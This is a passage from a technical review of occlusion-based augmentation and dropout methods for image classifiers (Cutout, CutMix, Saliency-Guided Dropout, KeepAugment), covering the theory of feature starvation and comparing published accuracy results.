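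DeVries and Taylor found that training a ResNet-18 with Cutout made activations in the early layers stronger overall and produced more activations of moderate strength in the deeper layers. They take this as proof that the network uses a wider variety of features. But a large activation can still have little effect on the class score if the later weights applied to it are close to zero or another activation cancels it out.

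Removing parts of the test image, or of its feature maps, is a more direct check. When Zhong and colleagues covered half of each CIFAR-10 test image with random noise, their network trained with Random Erasing was 44% accurate, against 25% for one trained without it. It was therefore more robust to missing information, though some of the advantage may come from having trained on noise-filled rectangles. On 200 photographs of partly hidden objects, Singh and colleagues report that Hide-and-Seek raised accuracy by 3 percentage points, or six images.

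Ghiasi and colleagues ran the most informative version of this test. They trained one network with unit dropout and another with DropBlock, then removed either units or blocks from each at test time. Both networks tolerated the loss of single units, but the accuracy of the network trained with unit dropout fell faster when blocks were removed. Training on missing blocks therefore gave tolerance to both kinds of removal, which training on missing units did not.

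Hiding more of each image during training can lower a network's accuracy without changing how well its heat maps locate the object. Singh and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, with different shares of the image hidden. As the hidden share rose from 33% to 75%, a box drawn from the heat map for the correct class still matched the object about 58% of the time, but the box and the predicted class were both right less often, falling from 38% to 34%.

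The additional evidence may also lie outside the object. Singh and colleagues show a photograph of a fence in front of a house, and their network's heat map covers parts of both. Houses often appear behind fences, so the house was still a useful clue to the label when the training procedure hid the fence.

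## Why should hiding part of an image make a network use more of it?

Training lowers the loss in whatever way is quickest, and one strong clue per image is often enough. According to theories of dropout and occlusion, randomly removing parts of the input should change this in two ways. It penalises heavy reliance on one input, and it raises the loss again whenever the easy clue is missing, so the network keeps learning from the others. Both effects are easy to calculate in small models, but it is less clear how far they explain the behaviour of large ones.

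### The penalty inside dropout

In linear regression, a model predicts a number $y$ from features $x_j$ with weights $w_j$, and training minimises the squared error. Dropout sets each feature to zero with probability $p$ and divides the survivors by $1-p$. The average prediction is still $\sum_j w_jx_j$, but individual predictions now vary around it. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus this variance. Feature $j$ contributes $w_j^2x_j^2\,p(1-p)/(1-p)^2$ to the variance, and because the draws are independent, the contributions add up:

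$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(y-\sum_j \frac{m_j}{1-p}w_jx_j\Big)^2\Big]=\Big(y-\sum_j w_jx_j\Big)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$$

The first term on the right is the ordinary loss and the second is a penalty on large weights. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) identifies this as ridge regression, which penalises squared weights, with each feature rescaled by its typical size. *The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) extends the result to a broader family of random masks.

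Suppose two identical features both equal 1, the target is 1 and $p=0.5$, so that the factor $p/(1-p)$ is also 1. Weights of 1 and 0 predict the target exactly, as do weights of 0.5 and 0.5, so ordinary training has no reason to prefer either. The penalty is $1^2+0^2=1$ for the first pair and $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$ for the second, so dropout favours the even split. (It also shrinks the total. The lowest expected loss, one third, comes from weights of one third each.)

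This preference depends on the two features being removed independently. If they are always removed together, the penalty becomes $(w_1+w_2)^2$, which is 1 for either pair. A Cutout square nearly always removes or keeps neighbouring pixels together. By this argument, hiding squares should spread weight between distant parts of an image, but not among adjacent pixels.

The penalty is more complicated for classification. According to *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, dropout in logistic regression barely penalises a weight on examples where its feature is absent, which favours rare but informative features. It also favours such features when they combine with others to produce confident predictions, which fits poorly with Hinton and colleagues' original rationale that dropout prevents co-adaptation. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) proves that in linear classification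 the penalty can fall as a weight grows, and that in some cases it stays bounded however large the weights become. The even split found for regression therefore need not hold for a classifier.

### How an easy feature starves the others

The second argument concerns the learning signal. With two classes, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where the margin $z$ is positive when the network favours the correct class. The gradient for each weight contains the factor $1/(1+e^{z})$, which shrinks as the margin grows.

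Suppose the patch showing a bird's head contributes 4 to the margin and the patch showing its tail contributes nothing yet. The factor is $1/(1+e^4)\approx0.018$, so the network hardly learns from the tail, even though the tail is visible. With the head hidden, the margin is 0 and the factor is 0.5, about 28 times larger.

The average effect is smaller because a random square usually misses the head and sometimes covers the tail. If the square hides the head on 20% of passes and the tail on another 20%, the average factor for the tail is $0.2\times0.5+0.6\times0.018\approx0.11$, or about six times its value in ordinary training.

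*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation", in a setting where frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens with two coupled features of unequal strength, for two-class problems and under a linear approximation that holds for extremely wide networks.

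Dropping hidden units does not necessarily cure starvation. In a demonstration from the same paper, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When a small shift in the data made the horizontal coordinate sufficient on its own, the network did not use the vertical one, and adding dropout or weight decay did not change this. Dropout probably failed because the remaining units still carried the horizontal coordinate. Hiding part of an image removes the clue from the input itself, so this failure is not evidence against Cutout.

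Starvation can also be harmless. *Gradient Starvation* acknowledges that ignoring weaker features may even limit overfitting if the strong feature works equally well on the test images. The paper's remedy penalises the square of the network's output, which keeps margins small and gradients large. On ordinary test images, this penalty raised accuracy from 92.8% to 92.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.2% to 70.5% on CIFAR-100. If the penalty did relieve starvation in these networks, the previously missing features added little accuracy on CIFAR-10.

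### What Cutout and CutMix provably learn

Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, analyse both methods on artificial two-class data. Each "image" is a set of at least eight patches, each of which is a vector:

- One patch holds a feature that identifies the class. Each class has several such features, which are common, rare or extremely rare in the data.
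- One patch holds strong random noise, together with a faint copy of a common feature from either class.
- All other patches hold weaker background noise.

The network has one trainable filter per class, $w_1$ and $w_{-1}$, and applies both to every patch $x^{(p)}$:

$$f(X)=\sum_p\phi\big(\langle w_1,x^{(p)}\rangle\big)-\sum_p\phi\big(\langle w_{-1},x^{(p)}\rangle\big)$$

The function $\phi$ is a smoothed leaky ReLU, which passes positive values almost unchanged and scales down negative ones. Cutout sets a fixed number of patches, fewer than half, to zero. CutMix exchanges a random set of patches between two images and mixes their labels in proportion to the patches exchanged.

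All three training methods fit the original training images perfectly, but they differ on new images. The last column shows what the theorems imply for data in which 80% of images have a common feature, 15% a rare one and 5% an extremely rare one.

| Training | Features learned | Images classified at chance | Test accuracy in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | common | rare and extremely rare | 90% |
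| Cutout | common and rare | extremely rare | 97.5% |
| CutMix | all | almost none | nearly 100% |

The proof for ordinary training and Cutout compares how fast the network learns features and noise. A filter's response to a feature grows at a rate proportional to the number of training images that contain it, whereas its response to a noise patch grows at a rate that depends on the squared length of the noise vector. Oh and Yun choose the feature frequencies and noise levels so that the network learns common features fastest, followed by strong noise, rare features, background noise and extremely rare features.

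In ordinary training, the network first learns the common features. On the remaining images, it memorises the strong noise unique to each image, and the margin becomes large before the filters have learned the rare feature. The gradient then fades as in the bird example, but because of the noise rather than the head.

Cutout sometimes hides the strong noise but leaves the feature visible. When two of eight patches are hidden, this happens on 21% of passes. The feature then competes only with background noise, and the network learns rare features faster than background noise. It learns extremely rare features more slowly than background noise, and Cutout hides too few patches to remove all of that noise.

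CutMix needs a different proof, because the filters' responses can rise and then fall. Oh and Yun rewrite the loss as a function of each patch's contribution to the output. This makes the loss convex, so they can work out its minimum, where all patches from training images of the same class contribute equally. This is probably because the mixed labels depend only on how many patches come from each image, so the ideal score does too. Oh and Yun also prove that training comes close to this minimum.

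With equal contributions, the network learns even extremely rare features, but it also memorises all the noise. In the model this does no harm, because the noise in a new image is almost unrelated to the memorised noise. Oh and Yun warn that memorising noise could hurt performance on real images.

The Cutout theorem gives only limited support for the idea that Cutout makes a network use more of each image, because every image in the theorem has only one useful patch and Cutout can't teach the network to find a second. Cutout helps by hiding noise, and the network learns to recognise more kinds of image. CutMix does spread the evidence over all the patches of a training image, but most of those patches are noise. The Grad-CAM totals from Harris and colleagues showed no sign of such a spread in real networks.

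Oh and Yun looked for signs of the mechanism in ResNet-18 networks trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10. They scored the misclassified images on a published scale of typicality, where unusual images score low. The average was 0.687 for ordinary training, 0.679 for Cutout and 0.670 for CutMix. They conclude that networks trained with Cutout or CutMix learn harder features and misclassify only the most unusual images. But the differences are small, and any improvement that corrects the easiest mistakes first would produce the same order.

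### Two useful features in one image

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the claim that hiding one part makes a network use another. In its data, every class has two features, such as the nose and tail of an aircraft, and either is enough to identify the class. Most images show both clearly, while a small share show only one. The network is again shallow, but it has many filters per class and handles any number of classes.

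Ordinary training learns only one of the two features for each class, and the random starting weights determine which. Once the network can classify the training images correctly using that feature, too little gradient remains for it to learn the other. If augmentation weakens one randomly chosen feature in some of the images, the network learns both. It then classifies nearly all test images correctly, whereas a network given ordinary training misclassifies about half of those that show a single feature.

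The predicted gain in overall accuracy is therefore half the share of single-feature images. If 4% of test images show only one feature, learning both features adds 2 percentage points. So a network can use much more of each image while its in-distribution accuracy hardly changes.

The theorem assumes that augmentation reduces one feature to less than 40% of its usual minimum strength while leaving the other intact. Li and colleagues do not derive this condition from the size or position of a random square. The condition would fail if the square covered only the tip of the tail, or if it covered the whole aircraft and so removed both features.

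They also tested several augmentations on a VGG16 network. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 66.9% with Cutout, 67.4% with Mixup, 69.3% with random cropping and 71.5% with CutMix. The strong CutMix result fits their theory, in which CutMix both removes features and mixes images. The Mixup result fits less well, because their theorem for mixing predicts better accuracy on noisy images but no change on clean ones, yet Mixup added 3.7 points on the standard test set. Real test images may be noisy in the theorem's sense, or Mixup may help in a way their theory omits.

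### An explicit penalty in transformers

If dropout works through its penalty, adding that penalty directly to the loss should work as well as random dropping. Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis (2026) tested this in *Explicit Dropout* with a small seven-layer vision transformer. Their best penalty did better than the best form of random dropout on CIFAR-10 (86.4% against 85.5%) but worse on CIFAR-100 (56.8% against 59.1%).

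These mixed results are weak evidence for or against the even split, because the published formula omits the part of the penalty that favours it. The formula weights each pair of features by the probability that dropout removes both, and uses $p^2$ for every pair. This is correct for two different features with independent masks, but when a feature is paired with itself, the probability is $p$. At the experiments' dropout rate of 0.2, those weights should be 0.2 instead of 0.04.

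For the two identical features from the regression example, the published formula gives a penalty proportional to $p^2(w_1+w_2)^2$, which is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for 0.5 and 0.5. The missing term, $p(1-p)(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, distinguishes the two cases. If the experiments followed the published formula, they tested a penalty on the size of the network's internal values that puts no pressure on the network to spread the weight.

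### Dropout as random gradient masking

Even the correct penalty shrinks as a network gets wider. Suppose $n$ identical units each contribute $1/n$ to a prediction of 1. With $p=0.5$, the penalty is $n\times(1/n)^2=1/n$, which is 0.5 for two units but 0.001 for a thousand. Random omissions largely average out across many units, so adding redundancy to a wide network reduces the penalty only slightly.

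In *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025) prove that at a fixed dropout rate and learning rate, a very wide two-layer network with dropout behaves as if trained by random gradient masking. This method runs the whole network and computes all the gradients, then discards each unit's update with probability $p$ and enlarges the remaining updates to compensate. Dropout's penalty remains in the infinite-width limit only if the learning rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width, which would make training impractically slow.

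With gradient masking, the network always predicts with all its units present, so the method cannot force some units to substitute for others. In a test on two classes of handwritten digits, Chizat and colleagues found that gradient masking alone performed almost as well as dropout, while dropping units only when computing the prediction did not help.

Maass and Chizat (2026) extend the result to deep residual networks in *Dropout and Random Gradient Masking Are Asymptotically Equivalent in Large ResNets*. The gap between dropout and random gradient masking shrinks as depth and width increase. In small networks trained to tell the digit 4 from 7, the gap shrank as predicted and the two methods gave nearly the same test losses, while ordinary training followed a different path.

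Masking updates can also help large models that involve no images at all. Joo, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers*, skipped half of the updates at random while training language models. In a model with 130 million parameters, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 22.6 to 21.8. Their analysis shows that if each update $\Delta$ survives with probability $q$, masking adds the following term to the expected loss after a step:

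$$\frac{1-q}{2q}\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

Here $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The term is large when a step goes in a direction where the loss curves sharply upwards, so masking steers training towards flatter regions, which many researchers associate with better generalisation. Another explanation, from Chizat and colleagues, is that masking lets some units take larger steps than would otherwise be stable. Maass and Chizat consider it an open question why masking helps.

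This work supports optimisation noise over forced redundancy as the explanation for dropout on the hidden units of wide networks, but that finding does not carry over to hiding parts of the image. When a square covers the bird's head, every unit in the network loses the same information, and adding more units cannot average that loss away. Maass and Chizat similarly exclude dropout on the first and last layers, where its effect on the prediction persists however large the network becomes. That exception may include the early image experiments by Hinton and colleagues, who used dropout in a single late layer.

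The kind of removal also seems to matter. In tests by Ghiasi and colleagues, networks trained with DropBlock tolerated missing blocks better than networks trained with unit dropout. Both methods add noise to training, so noise in the updates alone would not explain the difference.

### What the theorems count as a feature

The feature-learning theorems apply to shallow networks and data in which each feature is a fixed vector, unrelated to the others. In photographs, a bird's head varies in size, angle and lighting, and a deep network has to learn to detect heads during training. Li and colleagues note that their analysis does not cover vision transformers, and they tested only small images. The proofs show that features can be starved and that this can be relieved, but they don't show how much of the accuracy gain from Cutout or CutMix on ImageNet comes from this mechanism.

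The theorems also assume that every feature predicts the class as reliably in the test data as in the training data, so learning another feature can only help. In real photographs, a feature may be a shortcut, such as the grass around a cow. When a square hides the cow's head and the margin falls from 4 to 0, the gradient factor rises 28-fold for the grass as well as for the cow's tail.

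## Is it better to hide the parts the network relies on most?

A random square often hides nothing important. In the earlier bird example, it missed the head on most training passes. Covering the head every time would strengthen the learning signal for the tail much more, but the network would then never learn from a head. Saliency-guided removal methods use a saliency map to find what the network relies on most, and hide it more often than random placement would.

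### Dropping influential units and regions

Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2018), in *Excitation Dropout*, changed which units dropout removes. Their saliency method starts with a probability of 1 on the correct class and passes it down through the layers. Each unit divides its probability among the units that feed it, in proportion to activation times weight, and ignores negative weights. This gives each of the $N$ units in a layer a share $e_i$ of the credit for the prediction. The chance of keeping unit $i$ is then

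$$p_i=1-\frac{(1-P)(N-1)\,e_i}{\big((1-P)N-1\big)e_i+P}$$

where $P$ is the base rate, usually 0.5. A unit with no credit always stays, a unit with all the credit always goes, and a unit with an average share, $1/N$, stays with probability $P$. In a layer of ten units, a unit with half of the credit stays only 10% of the time.

In a small network with three convolutional layers, this raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 80.1% with ordinary dropout to 81.9%. On Caltech-256, with only 50 training images for each of its 256 object classes, accuracy rose from 28.7% to 35.8%. Both methods used a dropout rate of 0.5, which accounted for part of the lead. When Zunino and colleagues tried three rates and compared each method at its best rate, the lead was 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.3 on Caltech-256. Bertoin and colleagues later repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a network of the same design and found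 no advantage (81.3%, against 81.6% for ordinary dropout).

These results are for units in a layer after the convolutional layers. When Zunino and colleagues instead dropped whole feature maps in the last convolutional layer, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 78.0%, compared with 76.9% without dropout.

Choe and Shim (2019), in *Attention-based Dropout Layer for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, hide regions of the feature maps. Their attention-based dropout layer is a module for convolutional networks and does not use attention rows. It averages the activations at each position over all feature maps and treats a high average as a sign of importance. On some passes, it zeroes every position whose average exceeds a fixed share of the maximum, such as 80%. On the other passes, it hides nothing and gives important positions extra weight.

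Accuracy depended heavily on how often the layer hid the important region. Choe and Shim fine-tuned a VGG network to distinguish 200 bird species, and it reached 67.6% accuracy without the layer. Accuracy was 69.0% when the layer hid the region on a quarter of the passes, 64.9% on half, 62.3% on three quarters and 57.4% on every pass, when the network never saw the most informative part of a bird during training. Choe and Shim still recommend hiding it on three quarters of the passes, because they wanted to locate objects rather than classify them. A later re-evaluation disputes the gains in localisation.

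Another method, from *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (2020), ranks features by gradient and mutes those with the highest gradients. It switches randomly between muting positions and whole channels, according to *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021).

### How Saliency-Guided Dropout works

Bertoin and colleagues designed Saliency-Guided Dropout after watching the maps of a VGG11 network narrow during training. It removes far fewer activations than the other methods, but does so on every pass, and the choice involves no chance. Let $z$ be the activations in the last feature maps for a training image, and $\psi_c(z)$ the score that the rest of the network computes from them for the correct class. The attribution of each activation is its value times its gradient, with negative results set to zero:

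$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\nabla_z\psi_c(z)\odot z\big)$$

Grad-CAM also uses activations and gradients, but it averages the gradients over each feature map and produces one score per position. This method scores each activation separately, so it can remove one detector's output at one position and leave the other feature maps intact there.

The mask removes the share $\rho$ of activations with the highest attributions:

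$$M_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }A_i\le q_\rho\\0&\text{if }A_i>q_\rho\end{cases}$$

Only a share $\rho$ of the attributions exceed the threshold $q_\rho$. The network then makes its prediction from $z\odot M$, and training lowers the usual loss for that prediction. By default $\rho$ is 0.01, so the method removes about 250 of the 25,000 activations in a VGG16, whereas ordinary dropout typically removes 20% to 70% of a layer.

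For example, suppose a feature map has eight activations and the rest of the network is a single linear layer. The gradient for each activation is then its weight, and the score is the sum of each activation times its weight. With $\rho=0.25$, the mask removes two of the eight activations.

| Activation | Value | Gradient | Contribution to score | Attribution | Value after mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
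| a | 5.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| b | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| c | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| d | 3.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| e | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| f | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| g | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Setting b and e to zero lowers the score from 4.0 to 0.8. Removing two activations at random would lower it by 1.0 on average. If the score is also the margin in a two-class problem, the gradient factor from the starvation example rises from 0.018 to 0.31, so the gradients for the weights on the other activations are about 17 times larger. The weights on b and e do not change in this step because their inputs are zero.

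The effect on the score also depends on how the activations are ranked. Removing the two largest activations, a and d, would raise the score to 5.0, because d counts against the class. Removing the two with the largest gradients, b and c, would lower it to 1.0.

During training the weights change at every step, and the ranking can jump about with them. Bertoin and colleagues therefore compute the mask from a second copy of the network, whose weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the current weights $\theta$. In general form, each step updates this average as

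$$\theta'\leftarrow\beta\,\theta'+(1-\beta)\,\theta$$

with $\beta$ slightly below 1. The averaging made little difference for a VGG16 on Imagenette (81.0% with it, 80.5% without) but accounted for most of the gain for a ResNet-50, which reached 75.0% with ordinary training, 75.3% without averaging and 77.5% with it. The whole procedure made training 25% to 34% slower.

### The accuracy gains in percentage points

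Bertoin and colleagues tested the method on Imagenette, Imagewoof (ten dog breeds from ImageNet) and three collections of aerial and satellite images (RSICD, RESISC45 and PatternNet). The table shows average accuracy over three runs. The "best alternative" is the highest accuracy among ordinary training, ordinary dropout, Excitation Dropout and two other methods that use saliency.

| Network | Data set | Ordinary training, % | Best alternative, % | Saliency-Guided Dropout, % | Lead, points |
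|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Imagenette | 67.2 | 68.7 | 81.0 | 12.3 |
| VGG16 | Imagewoof | 43.7 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 15.9 |
| VGG16 | RSICD | 55.6 | 58.4 | 75.9 | 17.5 |
| VGG16 | RESISC45 | 59.3 | 70.8 | 84.6 | 13.8 |
| VGG16 | PatternNet | 90.4 | 94.6 | 98.5 | 3.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Imagenette | 75.0 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 2.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Imagewoof | 45.8 | 48.2 | 53.6 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | RSICD | 69.4 | 71.8 | 71.1 | −0.7 |
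| ResNet-50 | RESISC45 | 78.3 | 84.4 | 82.8 | −1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | PatternNet | 98.5 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.0 |

The paper gives the five VGG16 leads as 18%, 35%, 30%, 24% and 4%, but these are relative gains. The 18% lead, for example, is 81.0% against 68.7%, a difference of 12.3 percentage points. The 24% lead for RESISC45 compares the method with ordinary dropout (68.1%) rather than with the best alternative (70.8%).

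With ResNet-50, Saliency-Guided Dropout came third on RSICD and RESISC45, behind the same two methods, which build saliency into the training loss, although Bertoin and colleagues write that it consistently beat all the baselines. The gap on RSICD is smaller than the variation between runs, and a version that gradually raises $\rho$ from 1% to 10% reached 72.6%. With ConvNeXt, the method led on all five data sets, by 0.5 to 5.9 points. On CIFAR-10 it tied with ordinary dropout.

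The baselines were weak because Bertoin and colleagues only resized the images for these experiments, without the flips and crops used in nearly every training recipe. They did test the effect of flips and crops on two large data sets, ImageNet and Places365 (photographs of scenes).

| Network | Data set | Flips and crops | Ordinary training, % | Ordinary dropout, % | Saliency-Guided Dropout, % |
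|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ImageNet | no | 39.5 | 47.4 | 58.8 |
| VGG16 | ImageNet | yes | 63.6 | 64.6 | 67.0 |
| VGG16 | Places365 | no | 37.7 | 43.0 | 46.4 |
| VGG16 | Places365 | yes | 47.2 | 47.9 | 54.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | no | 67.8 | 68.7 | 68.7 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | yes | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | no | 46.8 | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | yes | 54.7 | 54.6 | 54.4 |

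For VGG16 on ImageNet, the new method's gain over ordinary training shrank from 19.3 points to 3.4 once the images were also flipped and cropped. Flips and crops alone gave a gain of 24 points, more than the new method did. On Places365 the gain from the new method shrank less, from 8.7 points without augmentation to 7.4 with it. ResNet-50 had no significant gain on either data set.

It is unclear why VGG16 benefits so much more. VGG16 feeds all 25,000 activations into a very large fully connected layer, which can easily memorise training images, while ResNet-50 averages each feature map first. That may be part of the reason, but ConvNeXt also averages its feature maps and still gained 12 points over ordinary training on Imagenette.

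The experiments also lack two controls. They compare removing the top 1% of activations with removing a random 50%, but not with removing a random 1% or the 1% with the largest values. Removing a random 1% would probably do very little, so the targeting presumably matters. But the experiments don't test whether using the gradient works better than simply picking the largest activations.

### Broader maps, on a measure close to the method

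Bertoin and colleagues used three measures to compare the saliency maps of VGG16 networks on ImageNet test images. Area is the share of the map above half its maximum. A box hit means that the intersection of a box drawn around this area and the human-drawn box is at least half the size of their union. The human-agreement score measures how closely the maps match explanations that people produced.

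| Training | Area | Box hits | Human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Ordinary dropout | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Saliency-Guided Dropout | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.33 |

The increase in area is weak evidence that the network uses more of the image, because the measure is nearly circular. During training, the method removes the activations with the highest attributions, which discourages high attribution peaks. A lower peak can by itself enlarge the area.

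Box hits use outside information because people drew the boxes. But they also depend on area, because a box that covers less than half of the object's box cannot count as a hit, however well placed. A lower threshold would have enlarged the boxes for ordinary training, and the paper reports only one threshold. The human-agreement score does not depend as directly on the map's size, and it rose much less.

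Bertoin and colleagues also found that the share of active units rose from 9% to 58% in the last convolutional layer but stayed at about 40% across the whole network. As with Cutout, an active unit does not necessarily affect the class score. Testing the network on partly covered images would have shown more directly whether it had learned to classify them without the region it relied on most, but the paper includes no such test.

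### A comparison that found the opposite

Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp (2026), in *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification*, compared hiding the most salient region of an image, a random region and an unimportant region. They first trained a ResNet18 on whole images, then used this "teacher" to draw the saliency maps. Their saliency method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its gradient and sums the products at each position, so it resembles the attribution in Saliency-Guided Dropout.

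They then trained new networks on every original image plus four or eight copies, each with one black square. The square covered 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the image. For the high-saliency condition, they chose the square at random from the tenth of possible squares with the highest average saliency, and for the low-saliency condition they chose it from the lowest tenth. Each copy kept the same square throughout training.

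On CIFAR-100, training without cutout gave 62.65% accuracy. The table shows the results with four copies per image, averaged over three random seeds.

| Area hidden | Random square, % | Low-saliency square, % | High-saliency square, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 63.5 | 58.9 |
| 20% | 59.5 | 63.1 | 54.1 |
| 30% | 54.0 | 60.0 | 47.3 |

Hiding the salient region gave worse results than hiding a random one at all four sizes, and also with eight copies. The difference ranged from 1.5 to 7.1 points, and hiding the salient region was worse with every seed in all eight settings. The best result, 63.51%, came from hiding unimportant regions.

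That best result is only 0.9 points above training without cutout. It is the highest of eight low-saliency settings, and Ebrahimi and colleagues picked each run's best epoch on the same validation images they used to measure accuracy. They report no results on a separate test set. The drop in accuracy from hiding salient regions is much larger and more consistent, so picking the best settings and epochs is unlikely to explain it.

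No form of cutout improved accuracy on malware images, which were program files with each byte drawn as a shade of grey. The network classified them into 17 malware families with 72.8% accuracy without cutout. The best accuracy with cutout was 71.6% for random squares, 71.4% for low-saliency squares and 70.7% for high-saliency squares. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that a square may remove program structure that the network needs. This may not fully explain the drop, because random squares covering 30% of the image lowered accuracy no more than those covering 5%.

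### Protecting the salient region instead

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *KeepAugment*, had already proposed protecting what the network relies on. Their version of Cutout works as follows:

1. Compute the input gradient for the correct class and take its absolute value at each pixel.
2. Add up these values inside every possible square.
3. Draw squares at random until one falls below the 60th percentile, and blank that one.

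Recomputing the map at every training step nearly doubled the training time, but computing it from a smaller copy of the image removed most of the increase without lowering accuracy.

Protection helped more as the squares grew. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Gong and colleagues averaged five runs at each size.

| Side of square, pixels | Ordinary Cutout, % | With salient regions protected, % |
|---|---|---|
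| 8 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| 12 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| 16 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| 20 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| 24 | 94.9 | 95.6 |

At the smallest size, ordinary Cutout did slightly better. Gong and colleagues explain that a small square rarely removes anything vital, so Cutout benefits from its greater variety of squares. On ImageNet, protecting salient regions from CutMix raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 78.6% to 79.0%, and of a ResNet-101 from 79.9% to 80.3%. These gains are small, but the baselines were much stronger than those in the tests of Saliency-Guided Dropout.

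Two later papers criticise the method and propose alternatives. *KeepOriginalAugment* (2024) objects that an untouched region contrasts unnaturally with the altered image around it. *IPF-RDA* (2025) objects to using the input gradient to measure importance. A tiny, deliberately chosen change to an image can alter the predicted class, but the paper proves an upper bound on how much the gradient map changes with it, so the map may miss what decides the class. If so, the squares that Gong and colleagues avoided were not always the ones that mattered most, and a better map might show a larger benefit from protecting important squares.

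### Why the results conflict

How much is removed, and how often, best explains the conflict. Saliency-Guided Dropout removes 1% of the activations, which is too few to hide any part of the image. VGG16's 25,000 activations come from 512 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells, so even if all 250 removed activations were in the same cell, more than half of the feature maps would stay intact there. A black square placed over the image, however, hides the same pixels from every feature map.

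Larger removals do more damage in both studies. In the CIFAR-100 experiments with four copies, hiding the salient region lowered accuracy by 1.9 points compared with no cutout when the square covered 5% of the image, and by 15.4 points when it covered 30%. With Saliency-Guided Dropout, a VGG16 on Imagenette reached 81.0% accuracy with 1% of activations removed, 78.6% with 2.5%, and only chance level with 5% (the paper appears to have swapped the labels of two data sets in these results). ResNet-50's accuracy fell less, from 77.5% at 1% to 76.4% at 10% and 74.6% at 20%. Bertoin and colleagues do not explain why VGG16's accuracy collapsed. If fewer than 5% of the activations support the correct class, the mask removes all of them, which could leave the network with nothing to learn from.

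How often the regions were hidden may also have mattered. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' training sets, either four out of five images or eight out of nine had a square missing. Choe and Shim gained 1.4 points by hiding the salient region on a quarter of the passes, but lost 5.3 by hiding it on three quarters. Fewer occluded copies might therefore have done less harm, but Ebrahimi and colleagues did not try fewer than four per image.

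A square over the salient region can also hide the whole object while the label stays the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest this may explain the damage, and the results support it. On CIFAR-100, both the harm from high-saliency squares and the benefit of low-saliency ones grew with the size of the square. The benefit of protecting salient regions also grew with square size in Gong and colleagues' experiments. In malware images, where no single object can disappear, hiding the salient region was at most 2 points worse than hiding a random one.

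The evidence that fixed masks are the cause is weaker. In Saliency-Guided Dropout, the mask changes as the network comes to rely on something else. Ebrahimi and colleagues kept the squares chosen from the teacher's maps fixed, so the network could memorise a handful of versions of each image. This may be why even random squares hardly helped on CIFAR-100. DeVries and Taylor drew new squares on every pass and found a gain of 2.1 points on the same dataset without other augmentation. But hiding the salient region can still reduce accuracy when the mask is updated. The attention-based dropout layer recomputes its mask on every pass, and accuracy fell by 10 points when it hid the salient region every time. Gong and colleagues also updated their maps throughout training and still found it better to protect salient regions.

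Weak baselines explain why the gains from Saliency-Guided Dropout were so large, but not why Ebrahimi and colleagues found a loss. Their CIFAR-100 baseline was also weak, at 62.65%, so a regulariser should have had plenty of room to help. The networks also differed. The largest gains came from VGG16, while Ebrahimi and colleagues tested only ResNet18, and the larger ResNet-50 had gained nothing on ImageNet. No experiment has yet separately varied the amount hidden, how the mask is updated and the network.

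### When the strongest clue is a shortcut

Hiding the clue a network relies on most makes it use others, which may be better or worse. Choe and Shim give an example of worse clues from ImageNet. An ordinary network recognised snowmobiles by the vehicle, but the network trained with the attention-based dropout layer also used the snow and the trees. They saw little of this with the bird species, which share the same backgrounds, so the background is little help in identifying the class.

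Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022), in *MaskTune*, target the opposite case, in which the easiest clue is the shortcut. They train a network normally, draw a heat map for every training image with a variant of Grad-CAM, and blank all pixels whose heat is more than two standard deviations above the image's average. They then train the same network on the masked images for just one more epoch at a low learning rate, because faster or longer training made the network forget what it had learned.

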